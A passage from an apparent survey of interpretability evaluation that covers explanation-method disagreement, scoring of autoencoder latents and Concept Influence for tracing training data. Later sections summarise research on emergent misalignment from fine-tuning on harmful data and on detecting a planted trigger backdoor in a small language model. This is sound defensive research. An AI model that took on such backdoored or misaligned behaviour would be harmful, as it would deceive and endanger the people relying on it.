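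Most of these experiments also give people little chance to learn. Bogani and colleagues never told participants whether their answers were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 gave such feedback. A recruiter who used explanations for a year and saw how well the new employees performed might learn when to rely on the explanations.

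### Judging influential training examples

Koh and Liang proposed influence functions partly for debugging models and fixing datasets, which usually requires someone to read the highest-scoring examples. The earlier result on finding mislabelled digits relies on the assumption that the person checking notices every wrong label. This is easier with a handwritten digit than with a recruiter's past decision on a CV.

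People can't reliably tell by reading a training example whether it affected a model's output. Prototype models make this easy to demonstrate because they classify an input by comparing it with stored training examples, so researchers know which example decided the answer. Hase and Bansal's prototype model correctly classified a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive because the closest stored review was positive. But that stored review praised a first-time director's handling of a screenplay, and the researchers couldn't see why the model treated the two as similar.

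Kim, Meister and colleagues measured the same gap and found a correlation of 0.06 between one prototype model's similarity scores and people's similarity ratings. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people differ greatly when they rate vague qualities on a scale, and that the experiments did not show participants the model's scores. Noisy ratings would lower the correlation, so 0.06 may exaggerate the gap.

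An influential past application can look irrelevant for similar reasons. It may share a feature with the marketing applicant's CV that a reader overlooks, or it may have affected how the classifier treats career length in general. An application can also look relevant but have little influence. Suppose the training data contains a near copy of her CV, also rejected. A recruiter would probably point to it as the cause. But if the classifier already gives that rejection a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss is very small. Other things being equal, the near copy changes the parameters only a fortieth as much as an application whose outcome the classifier gives a probability of 0.6. The near copy may still have mattered earlier in training.

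Language models can make the same mistake, as when the judge in the OLMo-3-7B test preferred similar examples to LoGRA's more influential ones. A fairer test with people would show some recruiters the most influential applications and others the most similar ones. Both groups would then predict how the classifier's verdicts would change if it were retrained without those applications.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

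Human experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model make the predictions instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) justifies this by citing a positive correlation between automated scores and people's ratings of usefulness.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found two ways the stand-in can score well without learning anything about the model. The simpler is to do the task itself. They balanced the test so that always giving the correct answer would score 0.5. Given only the task description and the class names, the language model still scored above 0.7 on several datasets, presumably because it makes some of the same mistakes as the model it has to predict. Adding explanations changed the score only a little.

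The content of an explanation could matter very little, as one comparison shows. For a model that identifies people's professions from short biographies, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods scored 0.712 on the texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons.

A common remedy is to rename the classes "Class 0" and "Class 1", so the language model has to learn their meaning from the explanations. Poché and colleagues then tested a useless explanation that only named the predicted class. It beat every real method, because it revealed that Class 0 meant "surgeon". They recommend including this kind of explanation as a control, using several language models, and choosing tasks that the models can't easily solve without explanations. The language models they used in place of human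 judges had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

### Scoring descriptions of latents

Sparse autoencoders have too many latents for people to check, so language models usually write and score the descriptions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares four common scores.

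| Score | What the language model does with the description | What counts as a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how active the latent is on each token | High correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Decides whether the latent is active in a passage | Active and inactive passages correctly separated |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens fit the description | Marks on active tokens accepted, others rejected |
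| Purity | Rates how well passages fit the description | The passages that fit are the ones with the highest activation |

The mix of passages affects what a detection score means. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a version with 14 passages, of which four come from places where the latent is active and ten are random. The score is the share of correct answers. If the latent is inactive in all ten random passages, a language model that always answers "inactive" scores 71%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem:

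balanced accuracy = ½ (share of active passages judged correctly + share of inactive passages judged correctly)

Always answering "inactive" would then score 50%.

Balanced accuracy doesn't remove every shortcut. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing tests for 500 latents in GPT-2 small. The software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive passages but only 1.9 in active ones. A rule based only on the number of marks, without the description, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen had supplied this rule with the number of marks in the inactive passages. A rule without that information still scored 0.902 on 500 other latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

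Chen found no sign that the language models themselves were counting marks, and doesn't claim that published rankings are wrong. But a score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a description if a rule that never reads it can do better. Chen proposes checking that the language model beats every such rule, and that its advantage disappears when the descriptions are shuffled between latents. On passages without these clues, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it read the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions did contain information about when the latents were active.

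The scores are also unstable. When van der Ben and colleagues scored latents in the small language model Pythia-160M, the random choice of example passages accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%. For three of the four scores, the ten highest-scoring latents with one set of passages overlapped with the top ten from another set about as much as expected by chance. Rewording a description without changing its meaning also changed fuzzing scores. Average scores over many latents were steadier, so the instability matters most when engineers use the scores to pick out particular latents.

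Language models agree fairly well with people on this task. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the scoring for 30 latents, and GPT-5-mini gave the same answers 97.3% of the time. The correlation between the resulting scores was lower, at 0.74. This can happen if most passages are clearly inactive, and so easy to agree on, but a latent's score depends on a few difficult ones. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two language models agreed with each other on 80% or 87% of their pass-or-fail decisions, depending on the score.

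Some researchers ask for a rating instead of a prediction. *ScopeSAE* (2026) had GPT-4o rate 100 latents per method by a fixed set of rules. These came only from latents that had passed filters for activation strength and frequency, so the average ratings don't describe the whole dictionary.

Even if these four scores agreed perfectly with people's judgments, they would measure only how well an explanation describes the inputs that activate a latent, not how well it describes the latent's effect on the output. A description of the "John" neuron that listed only the two topics that activate it could score highly and still omit the word the neuron promotes.

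### Useful but false, faithful but useless

Simulation tests compare people's predictions with the model's real outputs, so they provide some evidence about faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) repeats the argument that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model makes the predictions.

But people can make good predictions from a false explanation. If an explanation named age when the hiring classifier relied on work experience, a recruiter who believed it would still predict most decisions correctly, because older applicants usually have more experience. A successful test shows that an explanation is useful for inputs like those tested and clear enough for people like the participants.

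A failed test does not show that an explanation is false, either. Colin and colleagues point out that a list of all the model's parameters would be completely faithful, but nobody could use it to predict anything. This is also the best argument against testing only faithfulness, because an explanation that nobody can use has failed too. The argument is weaker when software acts on the explanation, since an engineer can delete the applications with the highest influence scores and retrain the classifier without understanding why they scored highly.

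A clear but false explanation is more dangerous than a confusing one, because a recruiter may act on it, whereas a confusing one will probably make them ask for a better explanation. Human approval can't rule out that an explanation is false.

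## Comparing explanation methods and combining them

An engineer who doubts an explanation of the marketing applicant's rejection can run a second method on the same classifier and compare the two explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

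### How much methods disagree

Almost everyone interviewed about feature attributions said that the raw scores of different methods aren't comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these comparisons. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common. Three stricter versions also require the same position, the same sign, or both. The last two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features.

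They then applied six methods to models trained on tables, text and images. One network predicted whether COMPAS, an algorithm that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, had rated a defendant as high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of its features were negatively correlated for several defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

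Some of these measures are hard to interpret without a baseline. The data on defendants had only seven features, and feature agreement compared the top five. Two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average, so a score of 0.7 would be no better than chance. The level of detail also matters. On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP (a way to estimate Shapley values) was 0.90 when both scored whole regions. It was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

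Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) report similar disagreement in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*. They trained three DNA models to predict where five proteins bind, then used five methods to score every position in the sequences. The average rank correlation between two methods ranged from −0.021 to 0.373. The closest pair shared about 13 of their 20 highest-scoring positions. The researchers conclude that methods agree on fewer than half of these positions, but that is too pessimistic because their overlap measure, which was 0.494 for this pair, divides the shared positions by all the positions that either method chose.

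Most users would not notice such conflicts. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 3,575 genomics papers with the help of a language model and found that 86% used only one explanation method.

People who notice a conflict between explanations have no reliable way to settle it. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and in another third, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition. The explanation that seems more plausible may not be the one more faithful to the model. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no answer, and only two suggested measuring which explanation fitted the model better.

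### Methods that answer different questions

Two methods can disagree and both be right, because they often measure different quantities. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *GRANITE*. A model calculates

f = 3·X₁·X₂ + X₃ + 2·X₄

where X₁ averages zero and X₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Take an input with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 1, and ask how much X₁ contributed to the output.

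- One method fixes X₁ at 1 and averages over everything else. The positive and negative values of X₂ cancel, so the contribution is 0.
- Another keeps everything else fixed and compares the output with its average over X₁. The contribution is 3.
- The Shapley value divides the joint effect equally between X₁ and X₂, so the contribution is 1.5.

If we consider only inputs where X₂ is 1, the model becomes 3·X₁ + X₃ + 2·X₄, and all three methods give 3.

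Correlated features are the other source of conflict in this framework. If older applicants usually have more experience, some methods credit age with part of the effect of experience, because age helps predict experience. Other methods vary age independently and credit it only for how the model uses age itself.

Herbinger and colleagues use this analysis to divide the inputs into regions where the methods agree. An engineer might learn that experience helps managers and hurts apprentices, which a single average would hide. But the software chooses the regions because the methods agree there, so the agreement isn't evidence that any method is faithful.

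*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the general problem as a gap between the quantity a claim is about and the quantity a method recovers. Shanklin and colleagues found the same kind of gap between criteria for faithfulness, so scoring two conflicting explanations on one of these criteria may only replace the conflict between explanations with a conflict between criteria.

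### Four steps before reporting a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for deciding whether two feature attributions really conflict:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their baselines, and what each method does to make a feature "absent".
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with a much larger budget of samples or steps.
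4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps leave the methods matched.

The steps need adapting to the explanations of the rejected application. In step 1, one influence method might explain the score for "not recommended" and another the loss on the verdict. Step 2 would compare the random examples used for two concept vectors, or the starting point and seed of two retrained models. Step 3 would cover damping, the number of seeds and any layers the software skips. When Kowal and colleagues calculated influence scores from only one layer in every five or six, the correlation with the full scores stayed above 0.9 in almost all settings, but dropped to between 0.6 and 0.7 on two datasets.

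A strict user of the protocol would rarely reach step 4, because two methods that match on every choice and have no approximation error usually calculate the same thing. Any remaining difference probably comes from a software fault. When the choices differ, the GRANITE example suggests that a disagreement can reveal something about the model, as long as the engineer knows how the methods' quantities are related. Sarpong and Commey say that such a disagreement reflects the choices and not the model, but the gap between 0 and 3 in the example exists only because the model multiplies X₁ by X₂. With independent features and no interactions, the methods would have agreed.

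The choice of explanation method can also change which model appears better. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to diagnose chest X-rays and measured how much their highlighted regions moved during fine-tuning, using an overlap score where 1 means no change.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
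|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

Only the top two networks change places, although Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal. The swap still means that anyone who calls a network's explanations stable has to name the explanation method.

Explanations can differ because the models differ, even when the explanation method works correctly. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models that gave the same predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the pairs, the SHAP rankings of the features had a correlation below 0.5. The rankings agreed much better between models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, than between a tree-based model and a linear one. Two models can give the same yes-or-no answer while calculating quite different scores, so both explanations may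 be correct. After retraining the hiring classifier, an engineer therefore shouldn't assume that an unchanged decision still has the same cause.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that the classifier does or doesn't rely on work experience. A method that is right 80% of the time indicates that the classifier does, which raises the probability to 80%. If a second method is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, getting the same result from it raises the probability to 94%. If the second method makes the same errors as the first, the probability stays at 80%.

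Mathematics guarantees some agreement between methods. KernelSHAP, when solved exactly, equals the Shapley value. Gradient times input is a one-step version of Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero and, as expected, the two agreed consistently on Krishna and colleagues' tabular data. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, also agreed.

Explanation methods that rely on the same gradient can all be wrong in the same way. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034. Every method that uses only this gradient would assign the feature little importance. That correctly describes the effect of a small further increase in x, but not the effect of removing the feature.

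Shared data causes the same problem. If the experienced applicants in the example set are also older, two methods of making an "experience" vector will both pick up age, and their scores will agree for the wrong reason. Two scores from the same layer can both miss a concept that the classifier uses in another layer. Influence scores from K-FAC and EK-FAC rely on mostly the same simplified curvature, and if the engineer calculates both from one trained model, they also share its random seed.

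In the genomics study, all five methods failed on two of the proteins, SP1 and TBP. The highest-scoring positions almost never matched the known binding sites. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the overall mix of DNA letters skewed the scores, since SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T. The models may also have relied on that mix, in which case no short list of positions could have explained their predictions well. Agreement between the methods couldn't have distinguished between these two possibilities.

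*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training a model, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. Because agreement on such a model is partly a product of its training, it is weak evidence that the explanations are right.

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they combine studies of what causes a disease. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, recommend comparing approaches that address the same causal question but have unrelated sources of bias. They also ask researchers to state in advance which way each bias would push the result. If two approaches with opposite expected biases still agree, bias is unlikely to explain the agreement. By their definition, running several statistical methods on one dataset isn't triangulation, because an unmeasured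 confounder would distort all the results.

*Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that agreement between methods is informative if they fail under different conditions, even when they share data. The two positions are compatible, because using methods with different assumptions can protect against a wrong assumption but not against a flaw in the shared data.

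An engineer can look for shared errors by measuring several concepts with several methods. The psychologists Campbell and Fiske introduced this technique in 1959, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks. Suppose two influence methods each score the past applications for their effect on the classifier's use of experience and on its use of education. The two methods' scores for experience should correlate strongly. If they correlate at only 0.3, while one method's scores for experience and education correlate at 0.8, the scores reflect the method more than the concept.

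### Influence on a concept

Influence functions draw on the training data and concept scores draw on the model's activations, so researchers can use each to check the other. Kowal and colleagues' method, Concept Influence, combines the two by finding the training examples that strengthened a concept inside the model.

The influence of a training example z is given by −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ), where the query f is usually the model's loss on one particular response. The gradient of f depends on the exact words of that response, so the formula can favour training examples that merely share those words. This is a problem for someone investigating a model that gives cruel advice, because they want to understand its cruelty in general rather than one cruel sentence.

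Kowal and colleagues therefore replace f with the activation of a concept:

c(x, θ) = v · a(x, θ)

Here a(x, θ) stands for one layer's activations on a text x, and v is the concept vector, which stays fixed. The influence of z on the concept is then

−∇c · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A positive score means that giving z more weight would move the model's activations on x further along v. The text x matters only through its effect on the concept.

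This costs as much as an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues simplify it in stages:

1. Replace the Hessian H with the identity matrix, which treats every direction as equally curved. The score becomes −∇c · ∇L(z, θ).
2. Use the chain rule to write both gradients in terms of the layer's activations. The score becomes −v · (Jₓ Jᵤᵀ) g, where g is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the activations. Jₓ and Jᵤ are matrices that record how the activations on x and on z change with the parameters.
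3. Replace the product Jₓ Jᵤᵀ with the identity matrix. This leaves −v · g, and the text x has disappeared from the formula.
4. Replace −g, the change in activations that would lower the loss, with a difference that is easier to measure: the activations on the training response minus those on the response the model would have written itself. This gives the Projection Difference, v · (a_training − a_own).
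5. Leave out the model's own response. What remains is the Vector Filter, v · a_training.

The Vector Filter and the Projection Difference can rank examples differently. Suppose the activation along an "evil" direction is 3.0 for one training response and 2.8 for the model's own answer to the same prompt. For a second prompt, the activations are 1.0 and −1.0. The Vector Filter ranks the first response higher (3.0 against 1.0), but the Projection Difference, which subtracts the activation for the model's own answer, ranks it lower (0.2 against 2.0). The model would already have answered the first prompt in much the same way, so it has little to learn from that response.

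Kowal and colleagues call these projections first-order approximations of Concept Influence, but the derivation doesn't bound the error from steps 3 to 5, so the name suggests too much precision. Step 3 assumes that training on z shifts the activations on every other text exactly as it shifts those on z. By step 5, the score only measures how strongly a training example expresses the concept, which is closer to resemblance than to influence. An experiment is needed to test whether the score still predicts the effect of training.

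### Filtering harmful training data

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow field starts to behave badly in others. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model from Alibaba, on four datasets: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with wrong answers. Each dataset was half harmful and half normal.

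A language model judge rated the fine-tuned model's answers for "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used the worst answers as queries for the two gradient-based methods and scored every training example with all four methods. They then removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had the judge rate its new answers.

Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the "evil" rating on all four datasets. Training on only the worst 10–20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset had a rating of about 1, and the model trained on a selected subset had a rating about ten times higher. Concept Influence separated harmful examples from normal ones better than ordinary influence functions did on every dataset.

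| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples | Result for the "evil" trait |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | Worked on all four datasets |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | Best on all four |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds | Good on opinions and medical advice, less reliable on mathematics |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds | Good on opinions and medical advice, sometimes failed completely on mathematics |

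The Vector Filter was about 20 times faster than the influence function. The full difference is larger, because these times exclude computing the inverse Hessian, which the influence function needs and the Vector Filter doesn't. The faster methods did well when the harmful examples resembled the behaviour the judge was looking for. A wrong answer to a maths problem about how many clips Natalia sold doesn't sound evil, so a filter for evil text has little to detect. The gradient-based methods can still detect that training on this answer changes the model.

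The ranking of the methods also depended on the trait and the model. For sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), the Projection Difference worked best on opinions and medical advice. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the Vector Filter did well, and influence functions were weaker than the methods that used a concept vector.

The three methods that used the concept vector mostly correlated better with each other than the two projections did with ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues conclude that vector-based methods and ordinary influence functions measure different notions of influence. Agreement among the three vector-based methods that an example was harmful would have been weak evidence, because a fault in the vector would affect all of them. Retraining is a better check because its result doesn't depend on the vector, but it isn't completely independent. The "evil" vectors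 and the judge both follow an earlier project on persona vectors, so the test may favour methods that share that project's definition of evil.

The Vector Filter, the method that needs the least compute, also worked on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Training on the full collection raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the Vector Filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" rating of 0.8. Part of the improvement in safety may come from training on less data.

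Concepts can also help people read a list of influential examples. Kowal and colleagues grouped training examples by the sparse autoencoder latents they activated, then added up the influence of each group. For a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking highest. Concept Influence ranked groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest, and removing its top groups changed the "evil" rating more than removing those of ordinary influence functions. But the autoencoder came from a Gemma model, so its labels describe the training texts, not what Qwen learned from them.

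### When the concept vector is wrong

Every score in the Concept Influence family depends on v, so an entangled vector (one that mixes two concepts) leads to the wrong training examples. Suppose a layer's first activation represents experience and its second represents age, and the "experience" vector is (0.8, 0.6). One past application would move the activations by (0.5, 0) and another by (0, 1). Their projections onto the vector are 0.4 and 0.6, so the second application ranks higher, although it has nothing to do with experience.

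The engineer wouldn't catch this mistake by removing the top-ranked applications, retraining the classifier and measuring the activation along the same vector. The activation would probably fall anyway, because age is part of the vector. The TCAV score would give false support too, since it uses the same vector. Retraining can also change what a direction represents, so v may not mean the same thing in the new classifier. The engineer should instead measure something that doesn't involve the vector, such as how the retrained classifier's output changes when five years of experience are added to a CV and the applicant's age stays the same.

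A vector that represents experience perfectly can also mislead if the classifier doesn't use that information. Concept Influence would then find the applications that taught the classifier to represent experience, which may have played no part in the rejection. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, and distinguishes it from estimation error, which comes from chance factors such as the random seed. Repeating the calculation with more seeds reduces estimation error but not the mismatch.

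Finally, the engineer may not know which concept to look for. In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues trained a language model with 33 million parameters to produce hostile text after a trigger. They compared dictionaries of directions learned before and after this training, and used the directions that had changed most as concept vectors. With these vectors they identified the planted training examples with high accuracy, even though they had found the directions without using any information about the trigger. A planted behaviour with an unusual trigger is an easy case, and a gradual bias in a hiring classifier would probably produce less distinct changes.

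### Cross-checking the rejected application

The engineer now suspects that the classifier rejected the marketing applicant because of her limited experience, and that it learned to do so from particular examples among the employer's 5,000 past applications. All the numbers here are invented.

The engineer makes an experience vector from CVs matched for age and education. The vector's TCAV score for "not recommended" is 0.08, while random vectors average about 0.5. A small step towards more experience therefore lowers the rejection score for 92% of the CVs.

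**Concept change.** The engineer rewrites the applicant's CV and 200 others to show more experience but the same education. The applicant's rejection score drops from 0.70 to 0.40, and the average drop, called the "experience gap", is 0.15. Rewording the CVs without changing any attribute moves the score by only 0.02 on average.

**Influential examples.** The query is the experience gap, so a past application's score is its influence on the rejection score of the original CVs minus its influence on the rejection score of the rewritten ones. The effects of anything the two versions share, such as a career in marketing, largely cancel out. The engineer selects the 250 applications that widen the gap most. Many are rejections of people with short careers, which fits the suspicion but doesn't confirm it.

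The engineer removes the 250 applications and retrains the classifier with ten seeds. As a control, the engineer repeats this with 19 random sets of 250 applications that have the same mix of verdicts. Removing the selected applications shrinks the experience gap to 0.06, while removing any of the random sets leaves it between 0.13 and 0.16.

Together, these results support the claim that the classifier relies on experience and that the 250 applications, as a group, contributed to this reliance. They don't show that any single application was necessary or guarantee that the applicant would now pass. If her rejection score is still 0.66 after retraining, other factors are leading the classifier to reject her.

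The four checks are not fully independent, because the last three all use the rewritten CVs. If the rewriting also added a line about leading teams, as GPT-4o did in the applicant's second CV in LIBERTy, the experience gap would partly reflect leadership, and the influence scores and the retraining would trace the wrong concept. The TCAV score doesn't use the rewritten CVs, so it provides some protection against this error. A second set of CVs, rewritten by people told not to mention leadership, would provide more.

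Lawlor and colleagues' advice about the direction of bias also applies here. Rewriting CVs probably exaggerates the effect of experience, because it tends to add unintended claims. Removing applications probably understates their effect, because the model can learn the same thing from those that remain. Finding no effect from rewriting would therefore have been strong evidence against the suspicion, and finding an effect from removal is strong evidence for it.

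The results could have conflicted in several ways. For example, if changing the CVs had revealed no gap, there would have been no gap to trace with influence scores. The engineer would then have used the applicant's rejection score as the query and measured whether removing the most influential training examples lowered it more than removing random ones.

| Concept score | Changing the CVs | Removing the selected applications | What the engineer may conclude |
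|---|---|---|---|
| Experience matters | Clear gap | Gap shrinks | The classifier relies on experience for CVs like these, and the group helped to teach it to |
| Experience matters | Clear gap | Gap stays | The classifier relies on experience, but its source is unknown. Other applications may teach the same thing, or the influence scores may be poor |
| No sign | Clear gap | Gap shrinks | The classifier relies on experience and the group helped to teach it to. The vector is faulty, or the analyst chose the wrong layer |
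| No sign | Clear gap | Gap stays | The classifier relies on experience, or on something that the rewriting added. The engineer should repeat the test with differently written CVs |
| Experience matters | No gap | Rejection score falls | The group contributed to the rejection, but probably not through experience. The vector may contain another concept, such as age |
| Experience matters | No gap | No change | The concept score has no support. The vector may be entangled, or the effect of a small step may not carry over to a realistic change |
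| No sign | No gap | Rejection score falls | The group contributed for some other reason. The engineer should look for what else its members share, such as a career in marketing |
| No sign | No gap | No change | The tests found no reliance on experience and no effect of the group. Effects too small for the tests to detect remain possible |

When a score and a measurement conflict, the measurement usually deserves more weight, because changing the CVs and retraining the classifier directly test what the scores only predict. If the measurement has a known fault, such as careless rewriting or too few seeds, the engineer should repeat it before discarding either explanation.
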